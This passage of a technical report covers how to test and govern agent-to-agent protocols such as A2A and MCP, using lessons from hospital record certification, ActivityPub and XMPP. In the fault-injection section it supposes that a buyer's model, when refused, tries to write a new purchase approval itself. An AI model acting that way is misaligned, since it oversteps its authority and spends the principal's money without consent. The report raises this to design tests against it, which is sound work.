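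According to the A2A Project, the kit can test ordinary messages, streaming and notifications over all three bindings. It can also make a client disconnect during a task, reconnect and cancel. In May 2026 it had stable test agents only for Python and Go, with placeholders for Java and .NET and nothing for Rust. The project still had to add checks for correct errors, for status updates sent before a task exists and for operations such as `ListTasks`. The test agents follow fixed instructions, so the kit tests the libraries and not a language model's judgement.

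The Java library shows why a project needs both kits. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.CR1 Released* explains that, before the candidate release, the team tested the library's support for version 0.3 with a TCK suite on all three bindings. The team then built an agent for the integration kit, and the post lists several bugs that the new tests led them to fix. One bug silently dropped events when the server sent several in quick succession, so a buyer's agent might have missed the event reporting that its order was finished.

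A team's own tests can't replace either kit. In January 2026, a related library passed every test inherited from the Java project but did not pass the TCK, according to WildFly's *A2A Java SDK for Jakarta 1.0.0.Alpha1 is released* (2026). The TCK's maintainers were rewriting it for version 1.0 at the time, so the fault may have been in either the library or the kit.

A2A's third tool, the Inspector, is a web page that connects to one agent and shows the raw messages beside a validation report. Ghumare recommends using it to check the card before writing any other code, because the first bug is usually there. The developer then sends one message and confirms that a task comes back, and opens a stream and confirms that its first event is the task. The last step is to register for notifications and shut down the client during a task to see whether the notifications still arrive. One developer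 can run all these checks in an afternoon, and they would catch many of the faults in this report.

### What hospitals learned from certificates and Connectathons

Healthcare has used the same kinds of test for longer. Inferno is an open-source program for testing FHIR interfaces, and the American certification programme for health records uses it. It acts as an app that logs in to a record system, requests a test patient's data and checks the replies. Inferno's test kits have maturity ratings. In a copy that Health Samurai hosts, a "high" rating normally means that people have used the kit on many systems and that the standard behind it is stable and fairly clear. The less mature kits come with a warning that the standard may contain conflicting information. A2A's testers could usefully add similar ratings and warnings, since an agent may fail a test of an ambiguous rule because the test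 is wrong.

Developers can also write software that passes a fixed test without meeting the requirement behind it. In 2017 the record-system company eClinicalWorks agreed to pay 155 million dollars to settle claims by the US Department of Justice, without a finding of liability. According to the department, certification required the software to look up any medicine in a standard list of codes, but the company had typed the 16 codes used in the test directly into its program. An agent's developer could unintentionally tailor the agent to a test by adjusting a prompt until ten sample orders succeed. Testers should keep some orders secret and change the products, amounts and wording each time.

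Since the late 1990s, Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), an organisation that writes profiles of healthcare standards, has run Connectathons, where engineers from competing companies spend several days testing their systems in pairs. Independent monitors inspect the messages, and a system usually has to succeed with three different partners. Three partners are much better than one because two companies can easily misread a specification in the same way, but a third that read it separately is less likely to make the same mistake.

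HL7 has held similar events for FHIR since 2012, partly to test the standard itself. Each part of FHIR has a maturity level. To reach level 2, a part must work between at least three independently developed systems, typically at a Connectathon. Level 5 requires use in at least five independent production systems in more than one country. MCP requires less, since only one reference implementation has to pass before a change becomes final. A second implementation, written by someone who has read only the specification, would better show whether the text is clear.

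Neither certificates nor Connectathons guarantee good results in a hospital. Most of the products in D'Amore and colleagues' study held certificates, but their documents still varied too much to import reliably. At a Connectathon, engineers can fix a fault on the spot, but a hospital may install an older version and configure it differently. American certification rules later added testing in live use for this reason. A buyer can take the same precaution with agents by placing a small real order through each new connection and following it to the delivery note.

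### VA marked tests as passed without recording a step

Test records can be unreliable. In March 2024, VA's new record system went live at the Lovell centre in North Chicago, which treats both veterans and military patients. The system had 100 interfaces with other systems, and a hospital official considered 95 of them critical. VA OIG's *Documentation Deficiencies for Electronic Health Record Interface Testing* (2025) examined the test records for a sample of 24 interfaces.

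Testers had marked four of the 24 interfaces as "passed" although the same records listed every step as "no run", which under VA's guidance means that nobody had performed it. The four interfaces handled patient monitors, medical images, beds and surgical instruments. Their 17 tests had 177 steps in total, and only three of the tests had any supporting file attached.

VA's testing director said that testers had watched another team carry out the work. That may well be true, and the inspectors confirmed that VA and Oracle had tested all 24 interfaces. The finding therefore concerns the records and does not show that the four interfaces were faulty or untested. But an engineer who later investigates a lost image won't be able to tell from the record which steps somebody watched or what appeared on the screen.

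Another problem was more serious for patients. In December 2023, three months before the opening, staff discovered in a meeting that a military doctor at Lovell could not order crutches and similar equipment from VA through the new system. Testing had missed this because nobody had written a test case for it. A second interface had a similar gap, in which VA's and the military's systems did not recognise each other's referrals to outside doctors. Staff arranged manual workarounds for both problems and were still using them in April 2025.

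The testers had worked from documents describing each interface, and the test cases for these two did not cover a hospital run jointly by two organisations. A traceability file would not have helped, since it can link a test only to a written rule. The remedy is to start with the people who will use the connection. For the chair orders, a tester should list everyone who may buy something, such as a manager, a temporary assistant and a colleague at a subsidiary, then follow an order from each of them through to delivery.

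VA also had to leave one test until after the opening. A cyberattack in February 2024 shut down a payment company's system that an interface depended on, and VA could not validate the replacement until January 2025, when it had a full month of data. Such a delay can be unavoidable, and it is acceptable if the record lists the test as outstanding, with a name and a date.

### How many tests are enough

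A2A has six official SDKs, for Python, JavaScript, Java, Go, C# and Rust. A client in any of them may meet a server in any of them. Each side may use version 0.3 or 1.0, which gives four version pairings, and there are three bindings. The number of combinations is

6 × 6 × 4 × 3 = 432.

If the agents are scripted and each test takes ten seconds, all 432 tests take 72 minutes, so the protocol's maintainers could run them every night. A project with less computing time can run 36 tests, one for each pair of client and server libraries, and rotate the versions and bindings among them. With a suitable rotation, each library is tested with every version pairing and every binding at least once. But each pair of libraries then uses only one of the three bindings, so the tests have a two-in-three chance of missing a bug that appears only between Java and Go over gRPC.

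Most companies need to test far fewer combinations. A supplier with one server and one binding has 12 to cover, from six client libraries in two versions each. A buyer with one agent and four regular suppliers has four pairs to test, plus any gateways between them. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone* shows that a small experiment can be useful, since testing six pairs was enough to find the one that fails. But its test agent answered every cancellation with an error, so a buyer would have to add a cancellation test.

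A language model changes the arithmetic because it may handle the same order correctly 99 times and wrongly the next. Suppose each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is close to 3 divided by *n*.

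| Runs, all successful | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

So 300 perfect runs support only the claim that fewer than about 1 per cent of orders will fail. A company that sends 10,000 orders a month could still have nearly 100 failures. With one failure in 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6 per cent.

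These figures depend on how the team chose and counted its runs. If it splits 300 runs evenly among ten kinds of order, each kind gets only 30, so one kind could still fail almost one time in ten. If it repeats a single order 300 times, the result applies only to that order. A team can also mislead itself by repeating a test until it passes. If the true failure rate is 1 per cent, a batch of 300 runs has about a 5 per cent chance of being perfect, but the chance of at least one perfect batch in ten is about 40 per cent. The team must report every batch. If it changes the model, the prompt or the tools, it has to start counting again.

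Testing all 432 combinations 300 times would take 129,600 runs, or about 26,000 dollars if each run costs 20 cents. Most of that money would go on using a language model to test libraries, which scripted agents can do almost for free. The effort is better divided like this:

| Test | Who runs it | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | Every agent, in live use | Every message |
| Conformance | The developer of each agent | The whole suite after every change |
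| Pairs of libraries, with scripted agents | The protocol's maintainers | All 432 combinations, every night |
| Limits, expiry and duplicates in ordinary code | Buyer and supplier | A few dozen cases on either side of each boundary |
| Complete orders with the real models | Buyer and supplier together | 300 runs for each kind of binding order, 30 for harmless requests |
| Faults during complete orders | Buyer and supplier together | Every fault with every regular partner |

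The fourth row saves the most test runs. Two orders, one at exactly 2,000 euros and another at 2,000.01, are enough to test the boundary if ordinary code compares the total with the ceiling, but if the model makes the comparison, even 3,000 perfect runs can't rule out one breach in a thousand orders. Model runs are still necessary for decisions that code can't make, such as whether to ask for a missing delivery address.

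### Five faults to inject

A tester can inject most faults with a proxy, a small program between the two agents that can hold, drop, repeat or alter messages. The supplier should provide a test account whose orders go through its real software but are not dispatched. In each case the tester should check the result in the order, stock and payment systems, because the task's state is only what the agent reports.

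| Fault | How to inject it | What must be true at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped reply | Deliver the order, then discard the supplier's reply | The warehouse has one order for ten chairs, and the buyer's records match |
| Duplicate | Deliver the same order twice at once, then again after the supplier's agent restarts | There is one order and one invoice |
| Unknown field | Add an unfamiliar condition to one order and an unfamiliar note to another | The supplier refuses the first and names the condition. It accepts the second and lists the note as ignored |
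| Stale approval | Hold the order until a minute after its approval expires | Nobody has booked or paid for anything, and the manager receives a new request for approval |
| Late cancellation | Cancel just after the courier has booked a van | The manager sees the booking and any charge, and the task does not show "cancelled" until the courier confirms |

The second test restarts the supplier's agent because a server that stores orders only in memory will recognise an immediate duplicate but miss one that arrives after a restart. The fourth test needs a real model on the buyer's side because the model may try to write a new approval itself when the supplier refuses the order. The tester should confirm that it can't.

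Faults can also combine. If the supplier's reply is lost and the manager then cancels the order, the purchasing agent has no task identifier to cancel with and must find the order by its number. Testing every combination isn't practical, so testers should start with those that could cost money or leave a wrong record. They should also test what happens when an agent requests another customer's task. The reply should be the same as for a task that doesn't exist, as Ghumare advises, because a different error would reveal which tasks are real.

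ProtocolBench, a benchmark by Du and colleagues (2026), compares whole agent protocols, including A2A and Agora, by running them through the same scenarios. It measures task success, delay, message overhead and robustness when agents fail. In a scenario with a queue of work, total completion time varied by up to 36.5 per cent between protocols. In the Fail-Storm Recovery scenario, the protocols also differed in how well the agents recovered. A program that chose a protocol for each situation shortened recovery by up to 18.1 per cent compared with the best single protocol.

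These results suggest that the protocol layer affects speed and recovery. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no consistent effect when they replaced A2A's bindings, but they were testing whether agents with working connections reached correct answers. Any comparison of protocols also has to run particular implementations, so part of the difference may come from the code rather than the protocol's design. For a buyer, the benchmark doesn't replace tests for the five faults above. A failed agent is fairly easy to notice, but after a duplicate order, every agent is still running and reports success.

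### What a reviewer should ask to see

Someone who has to approve a connection between two companies' agents should ask for evidence that another engineer could check.

1. The exact versions of everything in the test, including both agents, their SDKs, the models, the prompts and any gateway. *Conformance evidence*, a record kept by an independent MCP library, is a good example for the test program itself. It gives the program's version, a hash of its source code, the date and the commands, and describes the result as "reproducible evidence, not certification".

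2. A list linking each rule in the shared profile to a test, with a reason for every rule that has none. A second list should start from the people who will use the connection and what they need to do, because a rule that nobody wrote down will be missing from the first.

3. The result of every step, with the messages or screenshots that support it. The reviewer should reject any test marked "passed" whose steps nobody recorded, even if a colleague remembers watching it.

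4. Every test that the score leaves out, whether the team calls it skipped, pending, disputed or an expected failure. Client and server results should be separate.

5. The pairs that the team tested and those it did not, and any agent that has changed since.

6. For each injected fault, the records from both companies' order and payment systems. A log that ends with "completed" is not enough.

7. The number of model runs for each kind of order, with every failure and every abandoned batch. If the team claims a failure rate below 1 per cent, it needs about 300 independent runs without a failure, or more if some failed.

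8. Proof that the tests can fail. The team should switch off the price check in a test copy of the supplier's agent and show that the test for an order one cent over the limit then reports an error. If it still passes, it was not testing the limit.

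## Choose who sets the rules and who enforces them

A reviewer can ask a supplier for all this evidence, but neither A2A nor MCP obliges the supplier to hand it over. Somebody has to decide which rules are mandatory and act when a company breaks them. Five decisions matter most when agents belong to different organisations:

| Decision | A2A | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| What every implementation must do | A steering committee of companies | Core Maintainers vote, and Lead Maintainers can veto |
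| When a new version comes out | The same committee | The same people |
| Which extensions are official | The committee, by majority vote | The same people, through the proposal process |
| Who may claim to conform | Any company, since developers run the test kit themselves | A working group grades the official libraries, but nobody grades finished products |
| Who investigates a failure between two companies | The companies themselves | The companies themselves |

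The last row shows the largest gap. When orders disappeared at Spokane, VA's inspector general could question hospital staff and programme officials and compare their accounts. If a buyer and a furniture supplier disagree about a lost price ceiling, each has only its own records, and each has a reason to blame the other.

### Who holds the votes now

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, formed the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. MCP was among its first projects, and A2A joined in August 2026. According to Techzine, a Governing Board handles strategy, budget and membership policy, and a Technical Committee approves projects. Each protocol keeps its own decision-makers for technical rules.

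Large vendors dominate the Agentic AI Foundation's committee. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, says that each of the eight Platinum members has one seat. In July 2026 the foundation listed Anthropic as chair and Microsoft as co-chair, with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and OpenAI. Platinum membership costs 350,000 dollars and guarantees a seat on the board, but in December 2025 the foundation marked it "not available", so a ninth company could not have bought a seat.

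Individuals hold the votes in MCP. Anyone can propose a change through the SEP process, which was introduced in July 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Under the project's governance rules, the Core Maintainers meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals. Two of them are also Lead Maintainers, who can veto any decision and appoint or remove the other Core Maintainers. Only the Lead Maintainers can propose a change to the governance rules, and it must be approved by two-thirds of all Core Maintainers and by the Linux Foundation company that holds the project.

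MCP's original governance proposal assigned seats to individuals partly to "prevent capture by any single organization". However, both current Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work for Anthropic, which created MCP, so employees of one company can block any change to the protocol. They may use this power well, and under the rules they should explain their reasoning in public, but a supplier that depends on MCP cannot overrule them.

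Companies hold the votes in A2A. In March 2026 its steering committee had eight seats, held by AWS, Cisco, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. Neither announcement of the August move mentions a change to these seats. An experimental extension becomes official if at least half of the voting members attend and a majority of those present agree, so three companies can approve one when only four attend.

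Company seats at least show whose interests each vote represents, and no single company has a veto. But all eight companies sell software or services for building agents, and none of the seats belongs to a typical buyer. An office-furniture firm, for example, can comment on a proposal but cannot vote against a rule that makes price ceilings easy to ignore. Even paying members of the foundation had trouble taking part. Pineda (2026) acknowledges in *A Stronger Voice* that the route from wanting to contribute to doing so "stayed foggy".

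Conformance has a similar problem. Under its charter, MCP's SDK Working Group can promote or demote libraries by consensus, and its members maintain those libraries. They know the code best, and a separate project owns the tests, which limits favouritism. Still, a maintainer may hesitate to demote a colleague's library because they could later need that colleague's support for their own.

Other groups set some of the rules for agents. PPC Land reports that in April 2026 Google gave its Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in without passwords. An agent that orders and pays for chairs may therefore depend on rules set by three groups, one each for tools, delegation and payment.

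### What the adoption figures count

Axios reports that the foundation grew from fewer than 40 members at its launch to more than 250 by August 2026. It had 146 in February, according to Nalley, and 190 in May, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026). The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026) reports that A2A alone went from more than 50 supporting organisations in April 2025 to more than 150 a year later.

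These figures measure support, and a company can support a protocol without running any agents on it. Stars on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, are no better a guide to use. The Linux Foundation counted more than 22,000 stars for A2A in April, but in August the Agentic AI Foundation showed 6,198, probably because it counted only those from the past year. The Agentic AI Foundation's page also lists 262 contributing organisations, which is stronger evidence of interest but doesn't show how much the protocol is used.

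Named deployments are more informative than membership figures. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei has made A2A the standard link between its phone assistant, Celia, and the agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is adding support so that an assistant can start messages and calls. These uses may involve many people, but the announcement doesn't include the number of tasks or failures. API Evangelist's survey found only ten organisations with a readable Agent Card, which suggests that companies unfamiliar with each other use A2A much less than the membership figures imply. A buyer can get a more useful number by asking a supplier how many outside companies sent its agent an order last month.

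### Public standards bodies have only started

Three other bodies could give agent protocols a broader base than a vendors' foundation, but in the work described here, none had published a finished standard for communication between agents.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme for agents on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three aims: helping industry develop standards, supporting open-source protocols, and researching agent security and identity. NIST asked for comments on security by March and on identity by April. By late October it had published the second article in a series on identity and authorisation, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). NIST says its role is to support industry-led standards, so a company should not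 expect it to police A2A.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the standards for email and much of the internet, is deciding whether to start. It held a coordination session in March 2026, which Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* describes as an overview of existing work. A second session, on 23 July in Vienna, considered forming a working group. IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) records these votes, among others:

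| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 |

The votes were not binding, and the chairs took the question of scope back to a mailing list. Most people in the room wanted a group, but not the one proposed. The last two rows show 137 willing writers and reviewers but only 42 willing implementers, and a standard with that imbalance may end up as a document that nobody uses.

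The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes many of the web's standards, has a group on agent protocols that is open to industry and academia. The group published the first draft of a protocol in August 2025 (W3C, 2025). However, it is a Community Group, and W3C's *Charter — AI Agent Memory Interoperability Community Group* (2026), written for a related group, states that such groups do not produce W3C standards. A standard would require a Working Group with its own charter, and W3C's members would have to review that charter first.

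### American hospitals: certificates backed by money

HL7's standards were voluntary, and for years many American hospitals had no electronic records to connect. In 2009 Congress created the incentive programme for certified systems, and the government eventually spent more than 35 billion dollars on it.

The payments worked, at least in getting hospitals to adopt electronic records. A 2017 study in *Health Affairs* by Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared hospitals that qualified for payments with hospitals that did not. Among qualifying hospitals, the share with electronic records rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the programme and 14.2 points a year after it began. Among the others, the yearly rise went from 0.1 to 3.3 points. Both groups could buy the same software over the same years, so the payments probably explain most of the difference.

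Data exchange improved much less than adoption, as the inconsistent patient summaries and unsent prescription cancellations showed. Hospitals and vendors did what the government paid for. Companies would have less incentive to use certified agents, because no government pays them to do so.

Some vendors made sharing data difficult or expensive even though their software could do it, and no technical test could catch this. Congress later addressed the problem with penalties in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for software developers that obstruct the exchange of health information. A rule under the same law then required certified systems to offer a standard FHIR interface by the end of 2022.

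The certification rules are still changing. A final rule in mid-2025 added criteria for requesting an insurer's approval electronically. In December 2025 the health department proposed another rule, HTI-5, which would remove 34 of the 60 criteria and revise seven others, mainly to reduce the burden on developers. It would also drop a 2024 requirement that developers give users details of the predictive AI in certified products. A certificate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its date and the criteria in force at the time.

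### ActivityPub: the largest program sets the practice

W3C made ActivityPub an official standard in January 2018, but nobody certifies the programs that use it. The standard also left important matters open, including how a server proves a message is genuine. Mastodon adopted an early draft for signing web requests, and developers of other programs had to copy it to exchange posts with Mastodon's users. The property that marks a locked account, which Pixelfed failed to read, is also an extension to the standard that Mastodon made common.

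This informal leadership let Mastodon's developers fill gaps in weeks, without a committee, and let small projects copy code that already worked. But a newcomer that follows only the official text will fail to connect, and the users of smaller programs have no vote on what Mastodon does next. A phone maker could gain the same position with A2A. If Huawei's assistant required an extra field, every developer who wanted to reach its users would have to supply it, whatever the steering committee decided.

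The network's only penalty is blocking. After the Pixelfed leak, an administrator could cut off every server that had not installed the fix. That would protect private posts, but it would also separate users who had done nothing wrong from their friends. No organisation could forbid Pixelfed from describing itself as compatible while the fault remained.

### XMPP: an open standard did not keep Google connected

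Google launched its chat service, Google Talk, on XMPP in August 2005 and opened it to other XMPP servers in January 2006. People with an account on a small server could then chat with anyone on Google Talk. In May 2013 Google introduced Hangouts, a replacement that could not exchange messages with outside servers. The old service lost more connections in May 2014, when many XMPP operators began to require encryption between servers, which Google's servers did not support. Google ended what remained of its federation in June 2017.

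Google said that few large companies had joined the network. Its chief executive, Larry Page, complained in 2013 that Microsoft had connected its users to Google's service without opening its own in return. Spam from outside servers was another problem, and Google wanted to develop group video and other Hangouts features without waiting for a standard. Critics suspected that Google also wanted to keep users inside its own service. These reasons could all be true, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

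XMPP had an independent standards body and a public specification throughout, so neutral governance of the standard did not prevent this. The Agentic AI Foundation argues that A2A users are safe from "a single vendor's product decisions". That is fair for changes to the specification, but a large platform can stop accepting outside agents without changing it. A supplier that gets most of its orders through one platform needs a contract with a notice period long enough to find another route to its customers.

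### The case for urgent standardisation

*LLM Agent Communication Protocol (LACP) Requires Urgent Standardization* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2025) argues that the industry should agree on one protocol before incompatible practices become permanent. It compares the present with the "protocol wars" of early computer networking, and with mobile telephony, where common standards let equipment from different makers work together. Without a standard, developers must build a separate connection for each pair of systems, so the work grows roughly with the square of the number of systems.

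The proposed protocol, LACP, has three layers. The first labels each message with its purpose, such as a plan, an action or an observation. The second signs each message and numbers each transaction, and the third carries the messages over any network. The researchers sent 10,000 requests to a plain server and to an LACP server at each of three message sizes. For the largest messages, the signature and wrapping added 30 per cent to the size and 0.03 milliseconds to the response time. The LACP server also rejected a payment altered from 100 to 10,000 and a second copy of a valid message.

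In the experiment, signatures and duplicate checks added little overhead, at least on a single local machine. That is a good argument for making them mandatory, since A2A leaves both to the developer. How a server responds to duplicates also matters. LACP's server answered the repeated message with an error, but a buyer that had lost the first reply would still need the original order confirmation. The tests don't show whether the whole industry should adopt one protocol now.

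Li and colleagues answer four objections to their proposed standard. They argue that it won't stifle innovation, because it covers only basic communication and leaves the agents' intelligence alone. They also argue that tasks are not too varied for a common language, because a small set of message types can carry any content. They consider the extra processing justified by the gain in safety, and existing protocols too incomplete to rely on. The second reply leaves much of the problem unsolved, because agents that share message types can still disagree about the content, such as whether 2,000 euros includes tax.

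Protocols can also consolidate without a mandate. The TCP/IP protocol family won the protocol wars against OSI, a rival backed by governments and international committees, largely because working software already existed. Agent protocols have shown some of the same consolidation. IBM merged its own protocol into A2A in August 2025, and A2A and MCP now share a foundation, although no authority ordered either step.

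### The case for waiting

An early standard can preserve a mistake. If a law had required A2A 0.3, the protocol's maintainers would have needed a legislature's help to remove the redundant `kind` field. At the July meeting in Vienna, some proponents wanted the IETF to build a layer for managing sessions between agents, but one participant pointed out that MCP was about to remove sessions from its protocol, which it did five days later.

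Several experienced engineers argued for restraint, according to draft IETF minutes that a co-chair compiled from the note-takers' records with an AI agent. Stephen Farrell doubted that anyone had shown how to pass complicated permissions safely along a chain of agents, and suggested waiting for a proof of concept before filling the gaps. Richard Barnes thought the proposed layer looked like a problem for applications, not for a protocol. Brian Trammell favoured working on the smallest set of new features that agents need. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the A2A and MCP communities would rebuild working systems on a new base.

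These objections are strong against a complete new protocol but weaker against any common rules, because waiting does not prevent lock-in. ActivityPub's developers did not wait, and Mastodon's choices became the rules. Delay also leaves buyers exposed to failures that have undisputed remedies. For example, a supplier should refuse a spending limit that its software cannot read, whatever form messages take in 2028.

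It makes sense to standardise required behaviour before message formats because the same rule can work across formats. For example, "Check the approval's expiry immediately before booking" applies equally to A2A 0.3, A2A 1.0 and future protocols, although a test of the rule needs a small adapter for each format.

### Four ways to enforce a rule

| Method | Who pays | A failure it would catch | Strongest objection |
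|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary tiers | Library maintainers and their employers | A library that accepts an access token meant for another server | Maintainers grade one another, and a tier covers a library and not the finished agent |
| Purchasing requirements | Suppliers at first, then buyers through higher prices | An agent that ignores the buyer's price ceiling | Only large buyers can insist, and each may insist on something different |
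| Independent certification | Agent developers, through fees and delays | A false claim of conformance | Fixed fees favour large vendors, and fixed tests can lock in an immature design |
| Legal duties | Regulated companies and taxpayers | A company that hides a failure or cuts off a competitor's agents | Laws change slowly, and large vendors have the most influence over them |

Voluntary tiers are the cheapest option and already exist for MCP's libraries. They suit faults shared by every user of a library, because one repair fixes thousands of agents. They can't detect mistakes a supplier makes when using a library, such as failing to connect the price check.

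A purchasing requirement applies to the finished agent. A large company can refuse to order from any supplier whose agent fails the test for an order one cent over the limit, which gives the supplier an immediate reason to fix the agent. But if twenty large buyers each wrote their own rules, they would recreate the separate connections that A2A was meant to replace, and small suppliers would suffer most. Buyers can avoid this by naming a shared profile in their contracts and adding nothing to it.

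Under certification, the test is run by someone who gains nothing from a pass, although a certifier that depends on fees may hesitate to fail good customers. For agents, the harder problem is how often they change. Suppose a certificate costs 50,000 dollars, which is 0.05 per cent of yearly revenue for a supplier that earns 100 million but 5 per cent for one that earns a million. If the small supplier changed its model every month and needed a new certificate each time, it would pay 600,000 dollars a year. It would either leave the market or keep using an old model with known faults. A certifier could reduce the cost by examining only the ordinary code that enforces limits, not the model. The certificate would then stay valid until that code changed, but it would cover only what the code controls.

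Only legal duties work on a company that refuses to cooperate. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, for example, requires the largest messaging services to offer connections to competitors that ask for them. No standards body could have demanded that of Google in 2013. A law could require companies to keep records, report serious harm and honour a cancellation, and leave the technical details to a standard that experts can revise. Prescribing a message format in law would be a mistake while the formats are still changing.

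The right mix depends on what can go wrong. For agents that buy office furniture, a shared profile in the purchasing contract is probably enough, because the worst result is usually a refund. Agents that order medicines need independent certification and a legal duty to report harm, because a mistake can kill a patient and patients don't choose the pharmacy's software.

### A minimum arrangement

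An industry should build the five parts below in order, since each depends on the ones before it. The Agentic AI Foundation could host the first three, because it already brings together both protocols and many of the companies that would have to comply.

**1. A safety-critical profile.** It should apply to any action that spends money, discloses private information, affects medical treatment or can't be undone. Its rules should describe behaviour that a tester can observe:

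- The receiver refuses any condition or limit it does not recognise.
- Ordinary code checks the limit and the expiry immediately before the action.
- A repeated order has no further effect, even after a restart.
- An agent that receives a cancellation passes it on to every agent working for it, and reports "cancelled" only when they have confirmed.
- Every agent has a named organisation that answers for its actions after its credentials have expired.

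The last rule addresses a question Naveed Ihsanullah raised at the IETF session. Login credentials identify an agent while it runs, but an investigator may need to find its owner a year later. To limit vendors' control, at least half of the votes on the profile should belong to organisations that use agents but don't sell them. The profile should also lapse after two years unless the group renews it, so that an early mistake doesn't become permanent through neglect.

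A public registry of extensions should give each one's address, a plain definition, a contact, examples and the version that replaces it, and should state whether a receiver may safely ignore the extension. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, which keeps the internet's lists of protocol codes, already accepts some entries from whoever asks first and sends others to an expert. A registry for agents could divide entries the same way. Anyone could register a bookkeeping label in minutes, while an expert would check that the definition of a price ceiling mentions tax and delivery. A2A's April 2026 roadmap includes work on a registry, but the announcement doesn't specify whether it would list extensions or only agents.

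**3. Published test results.** Any company that claims to follow the profile should publish, at a fixed address, the evidence a careful reviewer would ask for, and update it whenever the agent changes. Buyers can then easily expose a false claim by rerunning a few tests and comparing the results. Publishing takes little extra work, because the developer has to run the tests anyway. It also helps small suppliers, which can show a sceptical customer the same evidence as a large vendor without paying for a certificate.

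**4. Shared incident reports.** *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, is a starting point. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though some may apply to companies that deploy them. The practices include setting up a channel for reports from outsiders, coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public. They cover near-misses as well as incidents.

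However, the document defines an incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's controls. Most of the failures in this report would not qualify. The sales agent that booked chairs for 2,600 euros did exactly what its own operator had told it to do, and the limit it broke was the buyer's. Agents therefore need a second kind of report, for cases in which each side followed its instructions and the combined result was wrong. For the chairs, it might look like this:

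```json
{
  "reportNumber": "IR-0031",
  "orderNumber": "PO-0417",
  "intended": "Ten chairs for at most 2000 EUR in total",
  "result": "Ten chairs booked for 2600 EUR",
  "buyerRecord": "Ceiling sent, task reported as completed",
  "supplierRecord": "Extension not recognised, ceiling ignored",
  "ruleBroken": "refuse-unknown-condition",
  "foundBy": "Accounts clerk, from the invoice",
  "status": "Supplier's fix in testing"
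}
```

Both companies must contribute to the report, because neither company's record alone is enough to explain the failure. They should tell each other about the failure within a day and file the report within ten days, even if they don't yet know the cause. The public version can omit their names.

A company will report little if whoever receives its reports can punish it for every mistake. In American aviation, pilots and air traffic controllers have since 1976 sent confidential reports of near-misses to NASA, which has no power over their licences. The body that collects reports of agent failures should likewise be separate from the one that grants or withdraws approval. The collecting body should pass on patterns of failures without naming who reported them, unless someone was seriously hurt.

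**5. Withdrawal of the conformance mark.** A conformance mark is a label that a company may display only while its product follows the profile. The mark's owner can enforce this through trademark law, and the Linux Foundation's company for MCP already publishes rules on using its trademarks. Withdrawal comes last because it depends on the profile for the rules and on published results or reports for most of the evidence that someone broke them.

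The owner should withdraw the mark if a company leaves a fault unrepaired or conceals one, but never merely because the company reported an incident. MCP's deadlines for its Tier 1 libraries are a reasonable model for repair deadlines. If a fault lets agents exceed spending limits, the owner should suspend the mark at once. The company should be able to appeal to people who neither compete with it nor buy from it.

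A purchasing agent won't detect the withdrawal when a logo disappears from a supplier's website, so the owner should publish a signed list of current marks, which the agent should check before each binding order. If the furniture supplier is no longer on the list, the agent sends no new orders and asks the office manager what to do about the ones already under way. Cancelling them all automatically could leave an office without chairs because of a fault that never affected its order.
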